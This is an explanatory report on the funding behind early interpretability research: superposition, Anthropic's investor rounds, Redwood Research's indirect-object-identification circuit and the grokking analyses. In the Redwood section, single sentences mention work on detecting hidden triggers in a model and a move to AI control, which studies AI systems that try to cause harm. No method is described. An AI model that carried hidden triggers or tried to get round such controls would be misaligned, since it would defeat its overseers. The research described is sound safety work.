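The earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that Elhage and colleagues knew of is *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016). The Princeton team studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from text. The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act, but it has only one list. The team argued that this list is approximately a weighted sum of the lists each meaning would have on its own, with more common meanings given more weight.

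They tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous ones. With 1,000 such pairs and a standard embedding method, the learned lists had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the predicted sums, where 1 means an identical direction. To separate real meanings, the team used sparse coding, which describes each word as a combination of a few of about 2,000 shared "atoms of discourse".

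Arora and colleagues acknowledge mostly public and philanthropic funders: the US National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the Simons Foundation, along with an IBM doctoral fellowship. Olah and co-authors at OpenAI later developed the idea into a hypothesis about polysemantic neurons in their Circuits articles. Anthropic paid for the first clear demonstration in a network whose true features were known, but not for the idea itself. By contrast, it had funded both stages of the induction-heads work.

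### What later theory has changed

In the toy model, features mostly occur independently of one another, unlike in real text. Wattenberg's experiments covered simple correlations. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied more complex ones by training the same kind of network on which of 10,000 common words appear together in Wikipedia passages. The network represented related words in similar directions, so interference between them helped it restore each word. For instance, "December" made "Christmas" easier to restore. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network restored that word better with the surrounding words than without them. The 2022 account, which treats interference as noise for the ReLU to remove, is therefore incomplete.

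Other researchers have scaled the model up. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that when a network stores all its features in superposition, its error falls roughly in inverse proportion to its width. In four families of open language models, the part of the error that depends on size was proportional to width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. Shi and colleagues caution that this match does not establish the mechanism, because the supporting measurements of overlap cover only the part of a model that turns activations into output tokens.

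In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied networks with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were present on average. Narrow networks dropped some features altogether. As width grew, the share of features stored rose smoothly to 100%, without the sudden jumps of the two-feature case. The width needed to store every feature grows roughly in proportion to the number of features present at once. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the geometric shapes, assuming the network uses all its capacity.

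Shi and colleagues also point out that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. If a network stores two features at right angles but rotates both by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features even though their directions don't overlap. Random starting weights can also produce polysemantic neurons in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own. The toy model thus demonstrates one possible cause of polysemanticity, but it's still unclear how much of the polysemanticity in real language models it explains.

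Universities produced much of this newer theory. Prieto and colleagues, at Imperial College London, credit the British public funders UKRI and EPSRC. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the model to learning over time. It acknowledges support from a philanthropic Schmidt Polymath Award, the National Science Foundation, the US Air Force and computing clusters at three universities.

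| Stage | Direct payer | Capital behind it | Borrowed inputs | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement: Arora and colleagues | Public agencies, Simons Foundation, IBM fellowship | Taxpayers, donors, a company | Existing embedding methods | Documented |
| Hypothesis about neurons (Circuits articles) | OpenAI | Investors and donors | The idea from word embeddings | Inferred |
| Landmark paper: Elhage and colleagues | Anthropic; Harvard for Wattenberg | Investors; university funds | The hypothesis | Inferred |
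| Comments from DeepMind, OpenAI and Conjecture | The three companies | Investors and company revenue | Draft of the landmark paper | Inferred |
| Comments from Redwood, MATS and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | The three organisations | Donors | Draft of the landmark paper | Inferred |
| Comments from independent researchers | Unknown | Unknown | The landmark paper | Unknown |
| Correction: Prieto and colleagues | UKRI, EPSRC | Taxpayers | The toy model, text from Wikipedia | Documented |

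## Was the money behind Anthropic's early papers commercial or philanthropic?

The money was commercial in legal form. Anthropic paid for its research in 2021 and 2022 with money from investors, who received shares in return. But several of those investors had a record of funding AI safety, and one couple has since given its shares away, so someone judging by motive could reasonably call the funding for some of the early papers philanthropic.

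### The first two rounds

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic at the start of 2021. On 28 May that year, Anthropic (2021) announced it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, led the round. The other investors it named were Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit. One of the stated purposes was to build tools to make large models more interpretable, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term".

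In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, joined by two associates, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. A balance sheet that leaked when FTX collapsed listed the stake in Anthropic at $500 million. If that was the purchase price, FTX and its sister companies supplied about 86% of the round.

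This time Anthropic presented its interpretability work as an achievement. It reported progress in "mathematically reverse engineering the behavior of small language models" and a first understanding of where "pattern-matching behavior" in large models comes from. These descriptions fit the two papers on induction heads, published in December 2021 and March 2022.

Both papers came out before the second round, so the first round presumably paid for them. FTX could have contributed only if some of its money arrived well before the announcement. "Toy Models of Superposition" followed in September 2022, about five months after the second round, when the company could draw on both rounds. Nobody outside the company can tell which round covered a particular salary. It is also unknown who paid the staff in the months before May 2021, although investors in the first round may have transferred money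 before the company announced that round.

The salaries behind these papers were small compared with either round. If the toy-models paper had taken all fifteen of its Anthropic authors six months of full-time work, at the invented rate of $30,000 a month each from the first section's example, it would have cost $2.7 million, or about 2% of the first round. Computing for large models probably took far more of the money, and interpretability researchers used those models too.

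### Why one might call it philanthropic

Tallinn had spent years funding AI safety projects. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Amodei approached him in early 2021 while looking for investors. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money that Open Philanthropy gives away. Bankman-Fried was also a large donor to causes linked to effective altruism. A start-up raising money only to build a chatbot would probably have attracted different investors.

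In a New York Times article from the day Anthropic listed on the stock market, Moskovitz says, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," and calls on Anthropic and its competitors to slow down. Jacobine (2026) reproduces part of the article in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The statement is weak evidence on its own, because Moskovitz was recalling his motive five years later, after he had become uneasy about the company. However, it fits what he was doing with other money when he invested.

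According to the same article, Moskovitz had earlier donated to OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, and then bought shares in Anthropic, which was founded by people who had left OpenAI over safety concerns. If his aim was the same both times, it seems odd to count the donation as philanthropy and the share purchase as ordinary business just because Anthropic could issue shares.

Anthropic also had nothing to sell to the public when it published the early papers. Singh reports in *Anthropic*, a magazine profile of the company, that the founders held back their chatbot, Claude, because they feared starting an AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude to the public the following year. Investors in the first round were therefore paying for a research programme with no customers, and the company told them so.

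### Why one might call it commercial

Anthropic's investors got part of a company, whereas a charity's donors get nothing back. A charity also usually has to spend a grant on an agreed purpose, but Anthropic mentioned no condition that reserved money for interpretability, and no promise to publish the results, in either of its announcements. Amodei told the first investors that the research should help Anthropic build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. An investor who cared only about profit could have found that attractive, even without a product.

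The shares also became extremely valuable. One press report put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion after the 2022 round. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, puts it at around $1.1 trillion on the day after its shares began trading in November 2026, about 275 times as much. Early investors gained less than that per dollar because the company kept issuing new shares, but grants rarely bring donors any similar return. According to a Forbes.kz headline, the company made Tallinn a billionaire.

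The money was partly philanthropic if investors accepted worse terms than a purely profit-seeking buyer would have demanded, because the difference was in effect a gift. Investors who paid the market price gave up nothing, however much they cared about safety. Checking this would require the share price in each round and some idea of what other investors were offering, and Anthropic's announcements contain neither. The fact that the investment paid off doesn't prove that anyone made it for profit, since in 2021 there was a real chance that the shares would become worthless.

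Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists interpretability among activities with "both a public benefit component and for-profit value", and gives this as the company's reason for keeping them in-house. By then, four years after the early papers, interpretability had more obvious commercial uses, so the statement is better evidence about the company now than about its investors in 2021.

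### What became of the shares

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. Some of the $500 million may therefore have come from customers, who had neither invested in Anthropic nor donated the money. The bankruptcy administrators sold the shares to repay creditors. Augment Pulse, a newsletter whose publisher owns Anthropic stock, reports that institutions bought a stake of roughly 8% in 2024 for $884 million. The newsletter gives the wrong year for FTX's investment, and the estate may have received more from other sales. The reported price is still well above the $500 million on the balance sheet, and the gain went to creditors, whatever Bankman-Fried had intended.

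Moskovitz and Tuna, by contrast, transferred their stake to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling it, a spokesman told the New York Times. He declined to name the non-profit. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. If the non-profit spends the proceeds on charitable work, the couple's investment will have become a philanthropic gift much larger than the sum they originally paid.

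But the transfer came more than two years after the toy-models paper. In 2021 and 2022 the couple still owned the shares and could have kept any profit. The gift supports Moskovitz's account of why they invested, but the money that paid for the induction-heads papers was still an investment rather than a grant.

Anthropic's founders may eventually give away even more. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, each of the seven held shares worth about $20 billion after the listing, and all have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes, although the pledges aren't legally binding. Chris Olah, who led the early interpretability work, is one of the seven, so his reward for building the company has come mostly from a rise in its value that later investors and customers made possible. Founders' shares are not payment for any single paper, but counting only salaries leaves them out.

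### How the capital changed

Investors known for funding AI safety mattered much less to Anthropic's funding after 2022. Amazon committed $4 billion in 2023 and another $4 billion in 2024, together more than eleven times what Anthropic had raised in its first two rounds. Parameter, an investor-news site, reports that Amazon's investment was later worth $60.6 billion and that Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns about 14% of Anthropic.

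Amazon and Google also sell computing to Anthropic. According to Parameter, Anthropic plans to spend nearly $100 billion with Amazon over a decade and $200 billion with Google over five years. The two companies can therefore profit both from their shares in Anthropic and from its spending on computing. Tallinn and Moskovitz had no comparable business with Anthropic.

Venture capital firms and other financial investors supplied much of the rest. Lightspeed Venture Partners led a $3.5 billion round in March 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The round that September raised $13 billion, according to the investment firm InterCapital, and Augment Pulse reports a $65 billion round in May 2026.

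| Date | Amount raised | Main investors | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn (lead) | Not announced |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried (lead) | About $4 billion |
| 2023–2024 | $8 billion | Amazon | Not announced |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | Lightspeed (lead) | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | Institutional investors | $183 billion |
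| May 2026 | $65 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia (leads) | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | $93.5 billion | Buyers on the stock market | About $1.1 trillion |

The table leaves out several rounds. Anthropic had raised a total of $141 billion by October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The 2021 and 2022 rounds make up half of one percent of that total.

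Customers became a major source of money too. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that the company's run-rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. Dina's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), a news report on the October filing, puts actual revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. Mowshowitz notes that the company still had $131 billion on hand, so over its whole history it had spent only about $10 billion more than it earned.

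Anthropic's later papers, on sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, were therefore paid for with different money. Funding for the 2023 and 2024 work most likely came from technology companies and venture firms, plus whatever remained of the FTX money. By 2025 customers were paying a growing part of the company's costs. The same team wrote these papers, but that isn't enough to extend the argument about philanthropic motives to them. Amazon may well value safety research, but its $8 billion investment in Anthropic, a major customer, is hard to describe as a donation.

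### How to classify the early papers

Whether the capital behind Anthropic is described as commercial or philanthropic, the three early papers still count as funded from lab budgets, apart from the share of the toy-models paper that Harvard presumably paid for.

The capital behind all three papers was commercial in legal form. There is a good case that the money behind the two induction-heads papers was philanthropic in spirit, because Tallinn led the only round announced by then, and Moskovitz and a non-profit joined it. The strength of that case is uncertain because Anthropic did not publish what each investor contributed, and Schmidt, McClave or the unnamed investors may have had ordinary financial reasons for investing.

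"Toy Models of Superposition" is harder to classify because FTX supplied $500 million of the $704 million Anthropic had raised in two rounds, or 71%. Nearly all of the total could be called mission-driven if Bankman-Fried is accepted as a safety-minded investor, but at most 29% could be if FTX's money is regarded as speculative or as its customers'. These shares assume that the two rounds can be pooled, although part of the first had already been spent by September 2022, when the paper was published.

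The answer depends on whether one looks at the investors' motive or the legal form of their funding. Without people who worried about AI safety, these papers probably wouldn't exist, or at least not so early. But the investors kept an asset that became far more valuable, so they didn't give up money as donors do. "Mission-motivated equity" therefore describes the first round better than either "commercial" or "philanthropic". It shouldn't be added to grants in a total, though, because the philanthropic share would then include money that its owners could get back with a profit.

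Even an exact split between commercial and philanthropic investors would not show how much the interpretability research cost. Anthropic gave no budget for interpretability in its two funding announcements, and its team of about 40 people in 2022 also trained models and studied their behaviour and social effects. The $704 million it raised was for all of this work.

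## Who paid for the indirect-object-identification circuit?

Donors paid for most of the research. Four of the five authors worked only for Redwood Research, a non-profit funded by grants, and the fifth also held a post at the University of California, Berkeley. Some of Redwood's donors had also bought shares in Anthropic. The team studied a language model that OpenAI had released for free.

### The task and the heads that solve it

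Most readers would finish "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small does the same. GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

The team generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the researchers measured how far the score for the correct name ("Mary") exceeded the score for the other name ("John"). The gap averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. A gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other. The correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

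A simple rule is enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that together carry out something close to this rule. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the sentence, which here is John.

| Class | Number of heads | Role |
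|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at each token which token came before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use those records to detect the same repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
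| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over if the name movers are switched off |

The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads, probably left over from an earlier draft. The full text of November 2022 lists 26 heads individually, and Nanda also gives 26 in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, recorded with three of the paper's authors.

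### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. Ordinary activation patching lets a replaced output affect the whole rest of the model, so the result mixes the head's own effect with the effects of all the later heads that read from it. Path patching measures a single connection, from a sender to a receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". Save what every head produces in both runs.
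2. Run the original again, but give the sender its output from the copy. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, so that the change can't reach the receiver through them. Save the signal that now arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original once more with that signal in place, and let everything after the receiver respond normally.
4. Measure how much the gap between the two names has changed. A large drop means that the connection matters.

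The team averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences. With the final output as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them raised the gap and attended mostly to "Mary". To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers simulated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

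The next receiver was the name movers' query, the signal that determines what a head looks for. Four heads had a strong influence on it, and these became the S-inhibition heads. They pass on two facts about "John": where the name first appeared and which name it is. The team separated the two by inserting signals from sentences in which one or both were reversed. The gap then came to roughly

2.31*p* + 0.99*t*

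where *p* is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it is reversed, and *t* is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the reversed one. Position thus counted more than twice as much as the name itself. With both reversed, the model preferred "John" by 3.16.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit back one more step and found the duplicate token heads and induction heads. The induction heads here seem to point to the first "John" instead of copying the word after it, but the researchers didn't work out how that happens.

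### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers knocked out every head outside it. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three different names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about who appears twice. The remaining heads produced a gap of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. But they left all the MLP layers in place. When every MLP layer after the first was knocked out, the model preferred the wrong name.

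The 87% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a cruder circuit of 13 heads came within 0.1 of the full model. The cruder circuit's weakness appeared only in a second test, which checked for completeness. If a circuit contains everything relevant, removing the same heads from it and from the full model should reduce their performance equally. The cruder circuit failed after removals that the full model withstood.

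The 26-head circuit passed this test when the team removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. It failed when they chose the heads by greedy search, which builds a list by repeatedly drawing a random sample of heads and adding the one that most widens the difference between circuit and model. The worst list produced a difference of 3.09, coincidentally also 87% of the original gap. The crude circuit did about as badly. Other parts of the model evidently matter once certain heads are missing, but the lists mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

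The backup heads are an example of the problem. When the team switched off all three name movers, the gap fell by only 5% because these backups took over. The researchers suspected this came from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network, but did not test the idea.

They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When the researchers added a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the handover, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again instead had no such effect. The researchers conceded that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

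### Does it generalise?

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at such sentences in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A model following the three-step rule should have no name left to choose when both names repeat, but GPT-2 small still chose correctly about 89% of the time in their version of the test.

| Sentence | Gap in the full model | Gap in the 26-head circuit |
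|---|---|---|
| "Mary" appears once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

On the harder sentences, the circuit outperformed the model it was supposed to explain. This happened because the test knocked out everything outside the circuit, which also cut every route into the duplicate token heads except the one from the second "John". The circuit therefore could not detect that "Mary" was repeated too, so it always correctly suppressed "John".

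Nainani and colleagues then used path patching to build new circuits for these sentences. Both new circuits contained all 26 heads and all 110 connections from the original. The circuit for two mentions of "Mary" had 10 more connections and the one for three mentions had 20 more, so the original connections made up 92% and 85% of the new circuits. The new circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the model's gap. This is good evidence that GPT-2 small reuses the same parts for related sentences, and it is also evidence that the three-step rule doesn't fully describe what those parts do.

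It is less clear whether other models use the same circuit. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some heads that directly affected the output attended to neither name. Arthur Conmy, a co-author, suggested in the notes to Nanda's walkthrough that GPT-Neo, which is the same size as GPT-2 small, solves the task by combining MLP layers.

### Redwood's funders

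Wang and colleagues thank eleven people for feedback and name no funder. The paper appeared at the 2023 edition of ICLR, a conference that still doesn't require a funding statement. The money therefore has to be traced through Redwood's grants:

- Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to Redwood, then a new organisation, totalling $9.42 million. A later grant record dates this support to 2021.
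- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) lists $1.274 million from Jaan Tallinn in the first half of 2022.
- Open Philanthropy recommended another $10.7 million, to last 18 months. The record of a later Open Philanthropy grant dates this one to August 2022.

The three amounts add up to $21.4 million, 94% of it from Open Philanthropy. A grant recommendation doesn't prove that the money was paid, but EA Forum's *Redwood Research* reports that by July 2022 the organisation had received over $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Redwood's staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's page on the first four grants before it was published.

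Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists the August 2022 grant on its website. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, but the grants to Redwood brought them no shares. The same few people therefore helped fund both the induction-heads papers, which count as company research, and the indirect-object-identification paper, which counts as philanthropy.

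All of these grants were for general support, which a non-profit can spend on whatever it considers most useful, and none of them mentions interpretability. Redwood also used its money for other research, training programmes and an office shared with other AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy probably knew about the interpretability work anyway, because Holden Karnofsky, then one of its chief executives, sat on Redwood's board.

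Records show that these donors funded Redwood, but the evidence that their money paid for this paper is indirect, though strong. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduced Buck Shlegeris, another co-author, as the leader of Redwood's interpretability research, so the paper was part of the organisation's main work and not a side project. The August 2022 grant came only about three months before the November text, which suggests that the earlier grants covered most of the cost.

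Jacob Steinhardt, the author with two affiliations, was a professor at UC Berkeley. The university presumably paid Steinhardt's regular salary, and it is unknown whether Redwood paid anything more. If each author counts equally and Steinhardt is split evenly between the two institutions, Redwood's share of the paper is 90% and Berkeley's is 10%. Redwood's share of the salary cost was probably higher, since a professor with a research group is unlikely to have spent as much time on the project as the Redwood staff.

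### What OpenAI and Anthropic contributed

The most valuable input from outside Redwood was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had published in full three years earlier. The researchers needed access to every internal number of a working language model. A single graphics card could probably have handled all the experiments, so salaries must have been the main cost. Without a free model, Redwood would have had to train one itself, and outsiders could not have checked the circuit as easily. Nainani and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, started from the same model and the same 26 heads.

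OpenAI appears in the paper only as a citation. This is normal scientific practice, but a reader who searched only funding statements and acknowledgments would miss the company's contribution. It would still be wrong to count OpenAI as a funder of interpretability here, since it built GPT-2 for its own research on language models. Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

Anthropic's contribution was conceptual. Wang and colleagues took their notation for attention heads from the company's 2021 framework paper and identified induction heads with the random-sequence test that Olsson and colleagues had published in 2022. Path patching instead generalised causal mediation analysis, which a team led by Jesse Vig had applied to language models in 2020.

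The team also built on EasyTransformer, a free software library by Neel Nanda for inspecting a model's internals. It is unknown who, if anyone, paid for its development.

### Redwood loses interest

By December 2022, a month after the paper's full text appeared, Redwood's leaders were having doubts about the whole approach. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recount in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that, during a week's break in Redwood's training programme in mechanistic interpretability, Shlegeris walked around the empty classroom wondering whether the method deserved so much effort, and became steadily more sceptical.

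They give several reasons. Earlier papers had led them to overestimate how well researchers understood models, although Ryan Greenblatt concedes that Redwood may not have read them carefully enough. Their own attempts had not advanced the field much. When they considered a specific safety problem, they often found an easier way to attack it than explaining the model's internals in detail. In one later project, on detecting hidden triggers in a model, simple methods worked better than the sophisticated ones they had developed.

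Redwood moved on to AI control, which studies how to prevent an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to. Shlegeris and Greenblatt are not neutral judges, since their organisation is now known for an alternative to interpretability. But they had invested heavily in the field they are criticising, and the failed completeness test in their own paper gives their criticism some support. Shlegeris still thinks interpretability research may be worthwhile, though for different reasons than the original ones.

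General support made this change of direction easy. A grant earmarked for interpretability might have kept Redwood working on circuits for longer, but it would also have left a record of who paid for that work.

### Arthur Conmy's three payers

Work on the circuit continued with money from other funders, and Conmy's career is an example. When Nanda published the walkthrough in late 2022, Conmy still had a Redwood email address and was studying why backup heads take over.

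In April 2023, Conmy and four co-authors published *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers had found the 26 heads through a long series of experiments, each of which someone had to choose and interpret. The new method automates much of the search. It starts with all the connections in a model and works backwards from the output, deleting each connection whose removal barely changes the result. In one test on GPT-2 small, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. These connections belonged to a circuit for comparing years, which Alexandre Variengien, another author of the 2022 paper, had helped discover. Researchers still have to choose the task and work out what the remaining parts do.

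It is unclear who supported Conmy during this project. The only personal grant on record came afterwards. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Arthur Conmy* records a grant of $52,000 in July 2023 for six months of interpretability research with Nanda, or about $8,700 a month, the size of a modest salary. The fund's team made the grant under the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

This record is far more specific than Redwood's. It names the researcher, the mentor and the research question, which was why models have negative name mover heads. It also cites Conmy's part in "Interpretability in the Wild" as a reason for the award. So Redwood's donors had paid for work that helped Conmy win support from other donors.

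The fund credits the grant with one paper by the time of writing. This was almost certainly *Copy Suppression* (2023), by Callum McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, which examines one of the two negative name mover heads. The head lowers a token's score if earlier layers predict it and it appeared earlier in the text. This keeps the model from being too confident when it copies. Wang and colleagues had guessed that these heads help the model hedge, and *Copy Suppression* largely confirmed this.

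Conmy then joined Google DeepMind, where Nanda leads an interpretability team, and worked on sparse autoencoders and other topics. In about a year, the funding for Conmy's research had moved from a non-profit's donors to a small grant fund and then to one of the world's largest companies. Philanthropists had largely paid for Conmy's training, but anyone who read only the affiliations on the later papers would think Google alone had funded them.

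| Stage | Direct payer | Capital behind it | Borrowed inputs | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark paper: Wang and colleagues | Redwood Research; UC Berkeley for Steinhardt | Donors, chiefly Moskovitz and Tuna; university funds | OpenAI's GPT-2, Anthropic's concepts, Nanda's software | Inferred for the paper, documented for Redwood's grants |
| Test on other sentences: Nainani and colleagues | University of Massachusetts Amherst | University funds | GPT-2, the circuit, path patching | Inferred |
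| Automated circuit discovery | Unknown for Conmy | Unknown | GPT-2, circuits found by hand | Unknown |
| Research on negative name movers | LTFF for Conmy | Donors | GPT-2, the circuit | Documented for Conmy |
| Conmy's later research | Google DeepMind | Company revenue | Skills gained on donors' money | Inferred |

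## Who paid for the analyses of grokking?

OpenAI presumably paid for the discovery of grokking, but it's unclear who paid for the best-known explanation of it. Neel Nanda, who did most of that work, had left Anthropic and had no employer at the time. Nanda may have lived on savings, a grant, or both.

### Generalising long after memorising

Developers keep some examples out of a network's training data to check whether it has learned a general rule or only memorised answers. In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples early but does badly on the held-out examples for a long time. Then, with no change to the data or training procedure, it starts to answer them correctly.

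*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described the effect in small transformers that learned tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, the numbers return to 0 after 96, like hours on a clock face, so 95 + 5 = 3. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the equations.

In their most dramatic example, the researchers trained a network on half of the division table. It answered almost all of its training examples correctly within 1,000 steps. But it showed little sign of generalising until step 100,000, and its accuracy on the other half approached 100% only after nearly a million steps.

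The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. For one harder operation, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. Weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks a network's weights during training, more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other adjustments. The networks never generalised on some operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, where they only memorised the training examples even with 95% of the table.

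Power and colleagues also plotted how a trained network represented the numbers, and found that the representations for modular addition lay around a circle. They noted the pattern but didn't work out how the network used it.

Four of the five authors list OpenAI as their affiliation, and the fifth, Vedant Misra of Google, was also at OpenAI during the work, according to a footnote. OpenAI presumably paid their salaries. The computing cost little, since each network had about 400,000 parameters and the experiments run quickly on a single graphics card.

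### Addition as rotation

Nanda and Lieberum first published their explanation of grokking in a forum post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, on 15 August 2022. Nanda, Chan and colleagues turned it into a conference paper, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, in 2023.

They studied a transformer with one layer that adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. The researchers found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds by rotating:

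1. It converts *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for *b*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the frequency *k* is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around the circle.
2. It combines the two points using the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and the matching one for sines. The result is the point for *a* + *b*.
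3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.
4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

The same method can be worked by hand with a smaller modulus, such as 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. The cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and the sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The identity gives (−0.223 × −0.901) − (−0.975 × −0.434) ≈ −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees, where 2 sits. Comparing this point with every possible answer produces the scores below.

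| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Adding a second frequency raises the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because the closest wrong answers at frequency 1 score badly at frequency 2. The extra frequencies matter far more with 113 numbers, because a single frequency would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998, almost level with the correct one.

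### How well the explanation fits

Nanda and colleagues checked the algorithm against the network. Of the 512 neurons in its MLP layer, 433 responded almost entirely to a single frequency. A formula with only the five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Replacing those scores with the formula's reduced the error on new examples to about a fifth of its previous level. The network got much worse when any one of the five frequencies was removed, but improved when everything else was.

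This is a much closer fit than Wang and colleagues achieved for the indirect-object-identification circuit, but the task is also far simpler. Each input has one correct answer, and people already understood the mathematics involved. In a later comment on his post with Lieberum, Nanda wrote that even this model has some details they didn't fully understand.

### Three phases of training

Knowing the finished algorithm let the researchers go back and look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while overall performance seems stuck:

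- Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five key frequencies remain in its output. It falls as the general algorithm improves.
- Excluded loss is the error on the training examples when those five frequencies are missing. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

An epoch is one pass through the training data. In the main network, the measures divide training into three phases.

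| Phase | Epochs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training error and excluded loss fall. Restricted loss and the error on new examples stay high. |
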